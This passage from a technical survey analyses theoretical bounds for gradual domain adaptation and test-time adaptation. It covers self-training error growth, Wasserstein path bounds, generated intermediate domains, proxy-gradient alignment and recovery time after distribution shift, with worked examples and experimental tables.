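The intermediate batches help only because we assume the clusters move a short distance from one batch to the next. If the clusters could swap places between two batches, the inputs would look the same whether or not they had swapped, and the labels would again be ambiguous.

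### One small step

Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, proved a bound based on this idea. They consider linear classifiers $f(x)=w\cdot x+b$ with labels −1 and +1, and limit the weights to $\|w\|\le R$. The score $y f(x)$ is positive when the classifier is right about an input. Training minimises the ramp loss,

$$r = \min\{1,\ \max(0,\ 1-y f(x))\},$$

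which is 0 for scores of at least 1 and 1 for every misclassified input. The average ramp loss $L$ is therefore never below the error rate. Because of the limit on the weights, an input can only have a score of 1 if it lies at least $1/R$ from the boundary. This distance is the margin.

The proof needs three main assumptions. First, some classifier in the model class must have a ramp loss of at most $\alpha^*$ in each domain. This can be a different classifier in each domain, so the correct label for a given input may change. Second, the shift must be gradual. For each label, the inputs in one domain can be turned into those in the next without moving any input further than $\rho$, where $\rho<1/R$. This limits the Wasserstein-infinity distance, which depends on the longest move instead of the average one. Third, the proportion of each label must stay the same across domains.

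If the inputs have a mean squared length of at most $B^2$, then one round of self-training on $n$ unlabelled inputs gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$L_{t+1}(\theta_{t+1}) \le \frac{2}{1-\rho R}\,L_t(\theta_t) + \alpha^* + \frac{4BR+\sqrt{2\log(2/\delta)}}{\sqrt n}.$$

The derivation of the factor starts with the old classifier's error on the new batch. Moving an input by at most $\rho$ changes its score by at most $\rho R$, so only inputs with scores of $\rho R$ or less can end up misclassified. Each of these had a ramp loss of at least $1-\rho R$. Their share $e$ is therefore at most $L_t(\theta_t)/(1-\rho R)$, since otherwise they alone would push the average loss above $L_t(\theta_t)$. The same bound limits the error of a system that predicts on the new batch before updating.

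The share of wrong pseudo-labels is thus at most $e$. The ramp loss lies between 0 and 1, so changing a share $e$ of the labels changes any classifier's average loss by at most $e$. The best classifier for the new domain therefore has a loss of at most $\alpha^*+e$ on the pseudo-labels, and the newly trained classifier does at least as well, apart from sampling error. Measuring the loss on the true labels instead can add another $e$, which gives the 2 in the numerator.

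### Many small steps

Repeating the argument over $T$ steps gives a bound that grows exponentially:

$$L_T(\theta_T) \le \left(\frac{2}{1-\rho R}\right)^{T+1}(\alpha_0+\epsilon_n).$$

Here $\alpha_0 \ge \alpha^*$ is an upper bound on the source model's loss, and $\epsilon_n$ is the last term of the one-step bound with $\delta/T$ in place of $\delta$. If each shift is half the margin, $\rho R=0.5$ and the factor is 4. The table is for an initial loss of 1% and unlimited unlabelled data. The middle columns come from applying the one-step bound repeatedly, which gives a tighter result than the formula above.

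| Steps | One-step bound repeated, $\alpha^*=0$ | One-step bound repeated, $\alpha^*=1\%$ | Formula for $T$ steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 5% | 16% |
| 2 | 16% | 21% | 64% |
| 3 | 64% | 85% | 256% |
| 4 | 256% | 341% | 1,024% |

The formula becomes vacuous at the third step, and the repeated one-step bound becomes vacuous at the fourth. Smaller steps don't solve the problem, because the factor at each step is at least 2, however small the shift. With $\alpha^*=0$, the bound grows about fifteenfold for each margin width the inputs move, even at the best step length of about 0.63 of the margin.

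Finite data loosen the bound further. With 2,000 inputs per domain, $BR=2$ and 95% confidence, the sampling term for a single step is 0.24, and the bound becomes vacuous at the second step. However, the bound stays at zero for any number of steps if the source loss is zero, the classes are separable with the full margin in every domain, and the data are unlimited, as in the rotating clusters example.

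### Loss that does grow exponentially

Kumar and colleagues also show that exponential growth can happen. In their example, the inputs are numbers, the margin is 1 and the classifier's threshold is 0. Half of all inputs are negatives at −10. Most positives are at 1, but a few (1% of all inputs) are at −0.49 and so are misclassified.

In each round, some positives move from 1 to 0.5 and then, in the next domain, to −0.49. Both moves are shorter than the margin. The classifier pseudo-labels the positives at −0.49 as negative, and self-training never moves the threshold left to recover them. If 0.5% of inputs move this way in the first round, 1% in the second and 2% in the third, the error rises from 1% to 1.5%, 2.5% and 4.5%. After six rounds it is 32.5%, and after seven every positive is misclassified. Yet a threshold at −5 would have had no errors in any of these domains.

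(The published example puts the misclassified points at −0.1. From there, moving the threshold left would lower the loss on the pseudo-labels, so self-training would correct the errors. Putting them at −0.49 restores the growth.)

Shorter moves slow the growth but don't stop it. With stops at 0.4 and −0.2, no input moves more than 0.6 at a time, but the share of misclassified inputs can still grow by almost a third every two steps.

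The example relies on a particular arrangement of points, and stronger assumptions about the data exclude it. Kumar and colleagues consider two equally common classes whose inputs follow round Gaussian distributions centred at $\mu_t$ and $-\mu_t$. The centres stay at least $B$ from the origin, where $B$ is a new constant, and move by at most $B/4$ per step. The best classifier's direction, expressed as a unit vector, then moves by at most 1/4 per step. If the initial direction is within 1/4 of the best one, it is within 1/2 of the best direction at the next step. They prove that this new best direction is the only minimum of a label-free loss within 1/2 of the initial direction, so a search limited to that region finds it exactly. Errors therefore don't accumulate, but the proof assumes unlimited unlabelled data and an optimiser that finds the minimum.

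### Why the model needs regularisation and hard labels

Self-training needs regularisation even with unlimited data, whereas in ordinary supervised learning regularisation matters less as the data increase. Without a limit on the weights, multiplying them all by a large number leaves every prediction unchanged but raises every pseudo-label score above 1. The old classifier, scaled up, then has zero loss on its own pseudo-labels, so training does not need to move the boundary to reduce the loss. Limiting the weights means that training must find a boundary with a wide margin, which protects the new classifier from the next shift.

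Soft labels cause a similar problem. If the current model gives an input a 70% probability of being positive and the new model trains towards 70%, cross-entropy is lowest when the new model also outputs 70%, so the current model is already optimal. If the 70% is rounded up to a hard label of "positive", training can lower the loss by raising the predicted probability.

The proof also depends on the ramp loss being capped at 1. The more common hinge loss keeps rising as an input gets further onto the wrong side of the decision boundary, so a few badly misclassified inputs can dominate training. Kumar and colleagues construct a case where this leads to 100% error after two small shifts, even though a single classifier would have been correct throughout.

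### Results on digits and portraits

Their experiments used a small convolutional network on two image datasets. Portraits contains American yearbook photographs to be classified by gender. The labelled photographs date from 1905 to 1935, and the target photographs date from 1969 to 1973. In rotating MNIST, the digits rotate from upright to about 60 degrees, and each image appears at only one angle. The table gives accuracy on the target.

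| Method | Rotating MNIST | Portraits |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 31.9% | 75.3% |
| Self-training on the target only | 33.0% | 76.9% |
| Self-training on all unlabelled data pooled | 38.0% | 78.9% |
| Gradual self-training | 87.9% | 83.8% |

The pooled method had the same intermediate images, so the advantage of gradual self-training comes from using them in order. The gain is much larger for the digits, where the shift is artificial and smooth.

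Regularisation (dropout and batch normalisation) had a large effect. Kumar and colleagues summarise it as 88% accuracy on the digits with regularisation and 46% without, but these figures come from two different experiments. When both versions started from the same unregularised source model, accuracy on the digits was 83.8% with regularisation and 45.8% without, and on Portraits it was 82.6% and 76.5%. Soft labels reduced accuracy to 44.1% on the digits and 80.1% on Portraits.

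More data did not remove the need for regularisation. In a version of the experiment where the same images rotated in steps of 3 degrees, accuracy using 2,000 images was 93.1% with regularisation and 55.7% without. Using 20,000 images, it was 87.4% with regularisation and 55.1% without.

Another experiment kept the same source and target but changed the path between them. At each of 20 steps, it replaced 5% of the upright images with fully rotated ones instead of rotating the digits gradually. Each domain still differed only slightly from the last, but the images that changed moved a long way. Accuracy was 33.5%, hardly better than with self-training directly on the target. This fits the proof's assumption, which limits how far any input moves, not how many move.

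### Adding errors instead of multiplying them

Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, replaced the exponential bound with one that grows linearly:

$$L_T(h_T) \le L_0(h_0) + O\!\left(T\Delta + \frac{T}{\sqrt n}\right) + \tilde O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nT}}\right).$$

Here $\Delta$ is the average Wasserstein distance between the joint distributions of inputs and labels in consecutive domains, so $T\Delta$ is the length of the whole path. The notation $\tilde O$ omits logarithmic factors.

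The main step bounds the change in a fixed classifier's loss between two domains $P$ and $Q$. Assume that the classifier's output changes by at most $R$ times the distance between two inputs, and that the loss changes by at most $K$ times the change in either the output or the label. Pair each example $(x,y)$ from $P$ with an example $(x',y')$ from $Q$. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
|L_P(h)-L_Q(h)| &\le \mathbb E\,|\ell(h(x),y)-\ell(h(x'),y')| \\
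&\le K\,\mathbb E\big[R\,\|x-x'\|+|y-y'|\big] \\
&\le K\sqrt{R^2+1}\;\mathbb E\sqrt{\|x-x'\|^2+|y-y'|^2}.
\end{aligned}$$

The last line uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. It holds for every pairing, including the one with the lowest average distance, and that average is the Wasserstein distance:

$$|L_P(h)-L_Q(h)| \le K\sqrt{R^2+1}\;W_1(P,Q).$$

Wang and colleagues then argue that self-training on $n$ inputs adds only a sampling error of order $1/\sqrt n$ to this change. Summing over $T$ steps gives the terms $T\Delta$ and $T/\sqrt n$.

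### Why the two results are compatible

The exponential example satisfies the linear bound because the two papers measure shift differently. Kumar and colleagues limit how far any input moves, and that distance stays below the margin throughout the example. The Wasserstein distance also depends on the share of inputs that move, which doubles each round. When a share $m$ of inputs moves from 1 to −0.49, the path length grows by $1.49m$ and the error by $m$. Over six rounds the path length is 0.47 and the error rises by 0.315. The increase in error is therefore exponential in the number of steps but proportional to the path length.

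The linear bound also leaves out the error that self-training can add without any shift. Kumar and colleagues give an example in which one round nearly doubles the ramp loss, and they prove that without shift the loss grows at most linearly, from $\alpha_0$ to $(T+1)\alpha_0$. With no shift and unlimited data, the one-step result of Wang and colleagues would allow no increase, because their proof assumes that the new model agrees with the old one on every training input. This assumption is natural with soft labels, which the old model already fits perfectly, but it may not hold with hard labels and limited weights, where the new boundary can move past some of the inputs.

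That step also means that the bound can't show a benefit from adapting. The inequality for a fixed classifier applies to the frozen model too, and gives

$$L_T(h_0) \le L_0(h_0) + K\sqrt{R^2+1}\;T\Delta,$$

with no sampling error. Whenever the linear bound guarantees a low loss for the adapted model, the frozen model has a guarantee at least as good. For the rotating clusters, where the frozen model ends up wrong about everything, the linear bound has to be vacuous. The exponential bound is the one that explains why self-training succeeds there.

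The experiment with gradually replaced digits shows the same weakness. Replacing 5% of the images at a time gives a path whose $W_1$ length equals the distance from source to target, which is the shortest possible. The linear bound is therefore no larger for this path than for gradual rotation, yet accuracy was about 34% with replacement and 88% with rotation. Wang and colleagues also allow Wasserstein distances that penalise long moves more heavily, but the bound is tightest with $W_1$.

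### How many steps are best

More steps increase the $T/\sqrt n$ term, because each round of pseudo-labelling adds sampling error. They reduce the $1/\sqrt{nT}$ term, because the method uses more data in total. Wang and colleagues fix a maximum average step $\Delta_{\max}$ and minimise the bound over $T$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$T \sim \left(\frac{1}{1+\Delta_{\max}\sqrt n}\right)^{2/3}.$$

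Without the hidden factors this is less than 1. But reaching a target at distance $D$ takes at least $D/\Delta_{\max}$ steps, so the recommendation is to take as few steps as the maximum step size allows.

The hidden factors can change this. For a three-layer network and ten domains of 2,000 inputs, the logarithmic factor is about 3,000. A factor this large would favour many more steps, but it also makes the last term of the bound about 22. The formula suggests a trade-off but doesn't give a usable number of steps.

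Wang and colleagues ran experiments on Portraits, a tabular forest dataset and two versions of MNIST. The target error first fell and then rose as they added steps. This agrees with their bound, but the margin argument explains the initial fall equally well, because with too few steps each shift is too large for most pseudo-labels to be correct.

### Bounds that do not grow with the number of steps

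*Gradual Domain Adaptation via Manifold-Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Saberi, Najafi and colleagues, 2024) obtains a bound that doesn't depend on $T$ by assuming that every domain belongs to a known family of distributions. At each step, the method trains a classifier for the worst of the family's distributions that are close enough to the current, pseudo-labelled domain, then uses it to label the next domain.

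Let $g(s)$ be the lowest worst-case error that a classifier can guarantee within distance $s$, and let $\eta$ be the largest distance between consecutive domains. Changing a label costs $\lambda$ in this distance. If the error limit at one step is $u$, then wrong pseudo-labels may put the estimated domain further from the true one, and the limit at the next step is

$$u' = g(2\lambda u+\eta).$$

Suppose $g(s)\le s/(3\lambda)+\alpha$. Then $u'\le \tfrac23 u+\eta/(3\lambda)+\alpha$, so each step carries over at most two thirds of the earlier error. If the error starts below $3\alpha+\eta/\lambda$, it stays below that level for any number of steps. With $\alpha=1\%$ and $\eta/\lambda=5\%$, the level is 8%. If the slope of $g$ exceeds $1/(2\lambda)$, each step can magnify the earlier error, and the bound grows exponentially again.

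For the two-Gaussian family, with centres at least $\ell$ from the origin, standard deviation $\sigma$ and steps of at most $\ell/3$, the bound is $e^{-\ell^2/(18\sigma^2)}$. At $\ell=6\sigma$ the bound is 13.5%, even though the best classifier would make about one error in a billion. It falls below 1% only when $\ell$ exceeds about $9\sigma$.

The assumption about labels is that consecutive *labelled* distributions are close. An operator can't check this from the inputs, and would also need to know the right family. In a test on digits rotated by 15 degrees per step, at 60 degrees the method was 8 percentage points more accurate than gradual self-training. It used learned image transformations to limit how the data could change, so the result doesn't test the Gaussian assumption.

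### Building the missing domains

Often there are no intermediate data, only a source and a distant target. He, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Gradual Domain Adaptation*, start from the same linear bound and note that its path term $T\Delta$ is smallest when the intermediate domains lie along the shortest Wasserstein path. Their method, GOAT, generates such domains. It computes features for the source and target inputs, finds the pairing with the lowest total distance, and places artificial examples along the straight line between each pair. The model then self-trains on these examples in order, moving from source to target.

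The linear bound depends on distances between labelled distributions, but the target has no labels. He et al. therefore assume covariate shift with respect to the features. They state that the distance between labelled distributions then reduces to the distance between feature distributions.

Even under this assumption, the shortest path can join the wrong clusters. Suppose the two clusters on the circle turn by 120 degrees. The positives and negatives don't overlap at any point in the rotation, so the assumption holds. But each source cluster is now 60 degrees from the target cluster with the opposite label and 120 degrees from its own. The shortest path therefore joins clusters with opposite labels, and self-training along it ends with every label wrong. Self-training on real batches from the rotation would have ended with the right labels.

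The next table compares the target accuracy of GOAT and gradual self-training on the same real domains. For GOAT, it shows the best result from generating one to four domains in each gap.

| Dataset | No real intermediate domains: self-training | No real intermediate domains: GOAT | Four real domains: self-training | Four real domains: GOAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST rotated by 45 degrees | 50.3% | 48.5% | 75.5% | 86.4% |
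| MNIST with shifted pixel values | 40.5% | 79.1% | 77.4% | 91.8% |
| Portraits | 73.3% | 74.2% | 82.0% | 83.6% |
| Forest cover type | 63.0% | 66.5% | 67.7% | 69.7% |

Generated domains helped most when pixel values shifted, a change that follows a straight line. For rotation, they helped only between real intermediate domains, where the gaps were small enough for straight lines to approximate the rotation.

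More recent methods use flows, which move examples continuously from one distribution to another. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Flow-Based Gradual Domain Adaptation*, point out that earlier flow methods often had to estimate the probability density of the target inputs, which is hard from samples. Their method learns the movement directly from the samples. They assume that each domain has a correct labelling function within the model class, and say that they don't discuss when the standard assumptions of gradual adaptation hold in practice. Having a correct labelling function for each domain doesn't by itself ensure that an example keeps its label when it is moved.

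*Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this more directly. Its method, FlowGDA, learns how features move across an ordered series of real domains. It also moves labelled source examples towards the current domain and trains the system so that the source classifier still gives them their original labels. This makes label preservation part of the training, but only for source examples. The later domains have no labels for checking whether the learned movement matches the real change.

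FlowGDA reached 97.0% on rotated MNIST, 99.2% on MNIST with shifted pixel values, 87.6% on Portraits and 76.1% on forest cover. Huang and colleagues list 83.8% for gradual self-training and 86.4% for GOAT on rotated MNIST. These match the figures in the original papers, which used rotations of about 60 and 45 degrees, so the comparison is not like for like.

### A path chosen by a designer and one imposed by deployment

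The results on optimal paths apply to offline adaptation, where a practitioner can collect the target inputs first, then choose and order the intermediate domains and generate more where the gaps are large. The practitioner can also discard a bad path and start again from the source model.

During deployment, an operator can't choose the sequence of domains or request an intermediate one between daylight and a tunnel. If an abrupt shift is larger than the margin, the one-step proof no longer applies. GOAT can generate the missing domains once enough inputs from the tunnel have arrived, but it also needs source examples, which a test-time system may not have kept. The operator must also assume that the shortest path between the two sets of inputs connects examples of the same class.

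The operator does control how often the model updates. Waiting for more inputs reduces the sampling error in each update but gives the domain more time to shift. Suppose the domain drifts by one margin width every 10,000 inputs. The one-step bound then requires fewer than 10,000 inputs per update, and with $BR=2$ its sampling term is still above 0.10. A designer could reduce this term by collecting more data at each stage of the path, but on a stream the speed of the drift limits how much data each stage can provide.

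## Recovery time when the training signal is a proxy for the error

The proofs for gradual shift assume that the model retrains on each domain until it minimizes its loss on the pseudo-labels. Tent and many other test-time methods take only one gradient step on a proxy loss for each batch. A guarantee for such a method has to relate the proxy loss to the true loss.

### When a step on the proxy loss helps

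*Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gave a simple condition. Its method gives an image classifier a second task that needs no labels. The system rotates each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the network predicts the angle. The two tasks share the network's early layers. At test time, the system updates those layers to better predict the test image's rotation, and then classifies the image.

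Let $g$ be the gradient of the true loss $R$ and $s$ the gradient of the proxy loss. Suppose the true loss is $L$-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most $L$ times the change in the parameters. A step of size $\eta$ on the proxy then gives

$$R(\theta-\eta s) \le R(\theta) - \eta\langle g,s\rangle + \tfrac{L\eta^2}{2}\|s\|^2.$$

The middle term is proportional to the step size and the last term to its square, so a small enough step must lower the true loss if the inner product $\langle g,s\rangle$ is positive, meaning that the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. Sun and colleagues prove this for convex losses, but the inequality holds for any smooth loss.

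In the two-input Tent example from the first section, the true labels determined whether the loss fell or rose. The entropy gradient for the scale and shift was (−0.171, −0.053). If A belongs to class 0 and B to class 1, the cross-entropy gradient is (−0.280, 0.098), its inner product with the entropy gradient is +0.043, and the loss fell. If both belong to class 1, the cross-entropy gradient is (0.220, −0.402), the inner product is −0.016, and the loss rose.

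The inner product therefore depends on the labels, and an operator can't compute it. Sun and colleagues had the labels and computed it on 75 test sets, covering 15 kinds of image corruption at five severities. The correlation between the average inner product and the reduction in error was 0.93 when the model reset after each image and 0.89 when it kept its updates. The rotation task was less useful for some classes. Many video frames of aeroplanes had black margins that revealed the rotation angle, and accuracy on aeroplanes stayed at 70.2%. Accuracy on dogs rose from 15.5% to 22.4%.

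### Alignment with an allowance for bias

A result about one step doesn't show how long a model takes to recover from a shift. Zhou and colleagues extend the idea to many steps by assuming that the gradients stay aligned. Write $\psi_t(\theta)$ for the expected proxy loss and $R_t(\theta)$ for the risk. Their condition is

$$\langle\nabla\psi_t(\theta),\nabla R_t(\theta)\rangle \ge \alpha\,\|\nabla R_t(\theta)\|^2-\zeta,$$

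with $\alpha>0$ and $\zeta\ge 0$. The strength $\alpha$ measures how much of the true gradient appears in the proxy gradient. The bias $\zeta$ allows the proxy to point the wrong way where the true gradient is small.

For example, if the risk is $\tfrac12(\theta-m)^2$ and the proxy has gradient $\alpha(\theta-m)+\xi$, the best parameter is $m$, but the proxy loss is lowest at $m-\xi/\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\xi=0.1$, a method that exactly minimises the proxy ends up 0.2 away from the best parameter, with a risk 0.02 above the minimum.

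The condition predates its use in test-time adaptation. *A Guide Through the Zoo of Biased SGD* (Demidovich, Sokolov and colleagues, 2023) compares nine sets of assumptions for gradient descent with biased gradients, and the weakest set contains an inequality of the same form. One application is compression, where a computer transmits only the largest components of a gradient. Keeping the largest tenth gives $\alpha=0.1$ and $\zeta=0$ for any loss, so the constants are known in advance, whereas in test-time adaptation they depend on the missing labels.

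Any proxy satisfies the inequality if $\zeta$ is large enough. If both gradients have norm at most $G$, then $\zeta=(1+\alpha)G^2$ suffices. The assumption therefore restricts the proxy only when $\zeta$ is small.

### Assumptions near the source model

Zhou and colleagues require alignment only within a distance $r$ of the source parameters $\theta_1$. In the same neighbourhood, they assume that the risk satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition

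$$\|\nabla R_t(\theta)\|^2 \ge 2\mu\,\big(R_t(\theta)-\min R_t\big),$$

where the minimum is over the neighbourhood. A model far above the minimum then has a large gradient, so descent can't stall there. They assume that the proxy is strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards by at least $\mu$ in every direction, and that its minimiser $\theta_t^\star$ lies inside the neighbourhood. Both losses must be smooth, and they must change by at most $L_x$ times the distance between two data points. Individual gradients have length at most $G$ and variance at most $\sigma^2$.

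Entropy doesn't fit these assumptions well. Doubling every logit makes all the predictions more confident, which lowers the entropy. The scale and shift in the Tent example can do this, so the entropy has no minimum at any finite setting. Within a bounded neighbourhood, its lowest point is on the edge, where the gradient needn't be zero.

The theory also assumes that the updated parameters never leave the neighbourhood, but Zhou and colleagues analyse plain gradient steps, which don't enforce this limit. They note that practical methods constrain adaptation, for example by changing only the normalisation layers. However, changing few parameters doesn't limit how far those parameters move. If the parameters leave the neighbourhood, the proof doesn't cover what happens next.

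### Dividing the stream into pieces

Zhou and colleagues handle gradual change by replacing the stream with one that changes only occasionally. They choose a resolution $\Delta_W$ and take the first domain as an anchor. The analysis treats later domains as equal to the anchor as long as they are within a Wasserstein distance of $\Delta_W/2$ from it. The first domain outside that range counts as a shift and becomes the new anchor.

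The stream must travel more than $\Delta_W/2$ from one anchor to the next. If $V_T$ is the sum of the distances between successive domains, the number of shifts $K$ is at most $2V_T/\Delta_W$. For example, a stream that moves by 0.001 at each of 10,000 steps travels about 10 in total, so it has at most 20 shifts at a resolution of $\Delta_W = 1$. The method also requires that no step is longer than $\Delta_W/2$.

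### How correlation shrinks a batch

Successive video frames resemble each other, so 200 frames contain less information than 200 independent images. Zhou and colleagues model this with a mixing condition, under which knowing the past changes the probability of any event $i$ steps ahead by at most $\varrho^i$, where $\varrho<1$. With $\varrho=0.25$, the change is at most 25 percentage points one step ahead and 1.6 points three steps ahead.

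The covariance between two gradients $i$ steps apart is then at most $2\sigma^2\varrho^{i/2}$. Adding up the pairs in a batch of size $B$ gives

$$\text{variance of the batch gradient} \le \frac{\sigma^2}{B}\,C_\phi, \qquad C_\phi = 1+\frac{4\sqrt\varrho}{1-\sqrt\varrho}.$$

The effective batch size is $B/C_\phi$, the number of independent inputs that would give the same variance bound. For $\varrho=0.25$, $C_\phi$ is $1+4(0.5)/0.5=5$, so a batch of 200 has an effective size of 40. For $\varrho=0.81$, the same batch has an effective size of about 5. These figures are conservative because the true variance may be below the bound.

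### A lower bound on recovery time

Recovery time is how long a model takes after a shift to bring its excess risk below a target $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Excess risk is measured relative to the proxy's minimiser $\theta_t^\star$.

The proof of the lower bound uses two possible worlds. After the shift, the best parameter is 0 in one and $\Delta$ in the other, and in both the risk and the proxy gradient have the form of the earlier example. $\Delta$ is large enough that no single parameter has an excess risk below $\epsilon$ in both worlds, so an algorithm must determine which world it is in to recover reliably.

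It sees only noisy proxy gradients, whose means in the two worlds differ by $\alpha\Delta$. Each batch gradient has variance $\sigma^2C_\phi/B$. Telling the two means apart with a failure probability of at most $\delta$ takes at least

$$\tau \ge \frac{4\sigma^2C_\phi(1-2\delta)^2}{B\alpha^2\Delta^2}$$

batches. The necessary separation is $\Delta = 2\sqrt{\zeta/\alpha+2\epsilon}+2\sqrt{\zeta/\alpha}$, and substituting it gives

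$$\tau \ge \sigma^2(1-2\delta)^2\,\frac{C_\phi}{B}\cdot\frac{1}{\alpha\big(\sqrt{\zeta+2\alpha\epsilon}+\sqrt{\zeta}\big)^2}.$$

With no bias, the last fraction is $1/(2\alpha^2\epsilon)$. For $\sigma=1$, $\delta=0.05$, $\alpha=0.1$, $\epsilon=0.05$ and an effective batch size of 40, recovery takes at least 20 batches. If the 200 inputs in each batch were independent, the bound would be 4 batches.

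Halving $\alpha$ quadruples this bound if the noise stays the same. Rescaling the proxy loss does not change the bound, because it multiplies $\alpha$ and $\sigma$ by the same factor.

The bound applies to every algorithm that learns about the new domain only through batch-averaged proxy gradients, but not to methods that use the inputs in other ways, such as estimating class proportions from a confusion matrix.

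### An upper bound for plain gradient descent

Zhou and colleagues also bound the recovery time of a simple algorithm that predicts on each batch and then takes one proxy-gradient step. Let $e_t$ be its excess risk. Combining the smoothness inequality with the alignment and Polyak–Łojasiewicz conditions gives

$$\mathbb E[e_{t+1}] \le (1-2\eta\alpha\mu)\,\mathbb E[e_t] + \eta\zeta + \frac{L\eta^2}{2}\Big(G^2+\frac{\sigma^2C_\phi}{B}\Big).$$

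Each step removes a fixed share of the excess risk, but bias and noise add some back. A smaller step size reduces the noise and slows the recovery. With a suitable choice, the recovery time is at most of order

$$\frac{C_\phi}{B\alpha^2\epsilon}\,\log\frac{\Delta_W+\epsilon}{\epsilon},$$

where the domain has shifted by at most $\Delta_W$. The size of the shift appears only inside the logarithm, because the excess risk falls geometrically.

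Apart from the logarithm, this depends on $B$, $\alpha$ and $\epsilon$ in the same way as the lower bound with $\zeta=0$. However, the full upper bound also contains a factor of $1/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the failure probability. At $\delta=0.05$ this factor is 20, whereas the corresponding factor in the lower bound is 0.81.

The result also requires a small bias, $\zeta/(\alpha\mu)\le\epsilon\delta/2$, and $BG^2\le\sigma^2C_\phi$. The second condition is very restrictive if $G$ bounds the length of every individual gradient. The variance then can't exceed $G^2$, so if $\sigma^2$ is the actual variance, the effective batch size can be at most 1, which excludes the batch of 200 that counts as 40. However, the proof only needs $G$ to bound the average gradient, and under that reading larger batches can qualify.

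In a simulation with one parameter, recovery time followed the predicted pattern. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.2 reduced it from 77 to 19 batches, and raising the batch size from 4 to 16 reduced it from 82 to 19. In both cases, the lower bound fell from about 16 batches to 4. Zhou and colleagues built the simulated proxy to satisfy the alignment condition, so the simulation tests the formulas but not whether real proxies satisfy the formulas' assumptions.

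### Is there an error floor?

Zhou and colleagues conclude from the lower bound that a biased proxy creates an error floor, a level of excess risk that no algorithm can get below. If so, the lower bound should be infinite for targets below that level. The table gives the bound, in batches, for $\alpha=0.5$, with $\sigma^2(1-2\delta)^2C_\phi/B$ set to 1.

| Target excess risk | $\zeta=0$ | $\zeta=0.01$ | $\zeta=0.04$ |
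|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 11 | 6 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 34 | 11 |
| 0.001 | 2,000 | 48 | 12 |
| Approaching 0 | No limit | 50 | 12.5 |

For a biased proxy, the bound stays finite and decreases as the bias $\zeta$ grows. With a larger $\zeta$, the proof has to place the two worlds further apart, which makes them easier to distinguish and weakens the bound. The lower bound therefore doesn't imply that bias speeds up recovery.

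In fact, the assumptions rule out a floor of this kind. Because the proxy is strongly convex and its batch gradients are correct on average, each step brings the model closer to the proxy's minimiser, apart from noise:

$$\mathbb E\|\theta_{t+1}-\theta^\star\|^2 \le (1-2\eta\mu)\,\mathbb E\|\theta_t-\theta^\star\|^2+\eta^2G^2.$$

The expected squared distance eventually falls to about $\eta G^2/(2\mu)$, which we can make arbitrarily small by reducing the step size. The risk differs from that of $\theta^\star$ by at most $G$ times the distance, so the excess risk can reach any positive target with any required probability, whatever the value of $\zeta$. Plain gradient descent can therefore guarantee recovery even when $\zeta/(\alpha\mu)$ exceeds $\epsilon\delta/2$, contrary to Zhou and colleagues' claim that no algorithm can. Recovery may take longer, with a time bound that grows as $1/\epsilon^2$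 instead of $1/\epsilon$.

The damage from a biased proxy is in the comparison model instead. At the proxy's minimiser, the proxy gradient is zero, so the alignment condition gives $\|\nabla R_t(\theta_t^\star)\|^2\le\zeta/\alpha$. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition then gives

$$R_t(\theta_t^\star)-\min R_t \le \frac{\zeta}{2\alpha\mu}.$$

An algorithm can match $\theta_t^\star$ perfectly and still have a risk this far above that of the best nearby model.

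The error has a true floor when it is measured against the best model. *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients* (Ajalloeian and Stich, 2020) studies gradients with a bias of length at most $b$. Under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, its bound on the gap between the loss and its minimum includes a term $b^2/(2\mu)$ that no choice of step size or number of steps removes. For the loss $\tfrac12\mu\theta^2$ with constant bias $b$, gradient descent converges to $\theta = -b/\mu$, where the loss is exactly $b^2/(2\mu)$.

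The frozen model is also in the neighbourhood, so the same inequality limits the harm from adapting. After recovery, with probability at least $1-\delta$ at each step, the adapted model's risk exceeds the frozen model's by at most $\epsilon+\zeta/(2\alpha\mu)$. Without the alignment assumption, a bound on excess risk relative to the proxy's minimiser doesn't limit this harm.

The limit is more useful when $\zeta$ is small. For $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the small-bias condition in the upper bound makes $\zeta/(2\alpha\mu)$ at most 0.00125, so the comparison model is almost as good as the best nearby one. But with $\zeta=0.02$ and $\alpha=\mu=0.1$, the gap between their losses can be as large as 1. For cross-entropy loss, that is the difference between giving the true class a probability of 90% and 33%. Even the best nearby model may be poor if the shift is large and the neighbourhood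 small.

Unlabelled inputs can't show which case applies, because domains with identical inputs have the same proxy loss whatever their labels.

### From one shift to a whole stream

A stream may contain many shifts, and the model has to recover from each. Zhou and colleagues call a problem $(\epsilon,\rho)$-learnable if some algorithm satisfies

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\Pr(e_t>\epsilon)\le\rho.$$

In other words, the expected share of steps with an excess risk above $\epsilon$ is at most $\rho$. They then count the bad steps. The $K$ shifts divide the stream into $K+1$ pieces, and all of the first $\tau$ steps in each piece may be bad. At every other step, the probability of exceeding the target is at most $\delta$. Therefore

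$$\rho\le\delta+\frac{(K+1)\tau}{T}.$$

With a failure probability of 0.05, 20 shifts, a recovery time of 100 and 10,000 steps, the bound is $0.05+21\times100/10{,}000=0.26$. Up to 26% of the steps may be bad, mostly during recovery.

Since the pieces only approximate the real stream, the target must also satisfy

$$\epsilon>\Lambda\Delta_W, \qquad \Lambda=L_x+\frac{GL_{\nabla\psi}}{\mu},$$

where $L_{\nabla\psi}$ limits how fast the proxy gradient changes with the data. The recovery time in the formula is the time to reach the stricter target $\epsilon-\Lambda\Delta_W$. The table applies this to the stream that moves by 0.001 per step, assuming $\Lambda=1$ and, generously, a recovery time of 100 in every case.

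| Resolution $\Delta_W$ | Maximum number of shifts | Target must exceed | Bound on the share of bad steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 0.5 | 0.46 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 0.2 | 1.06 |

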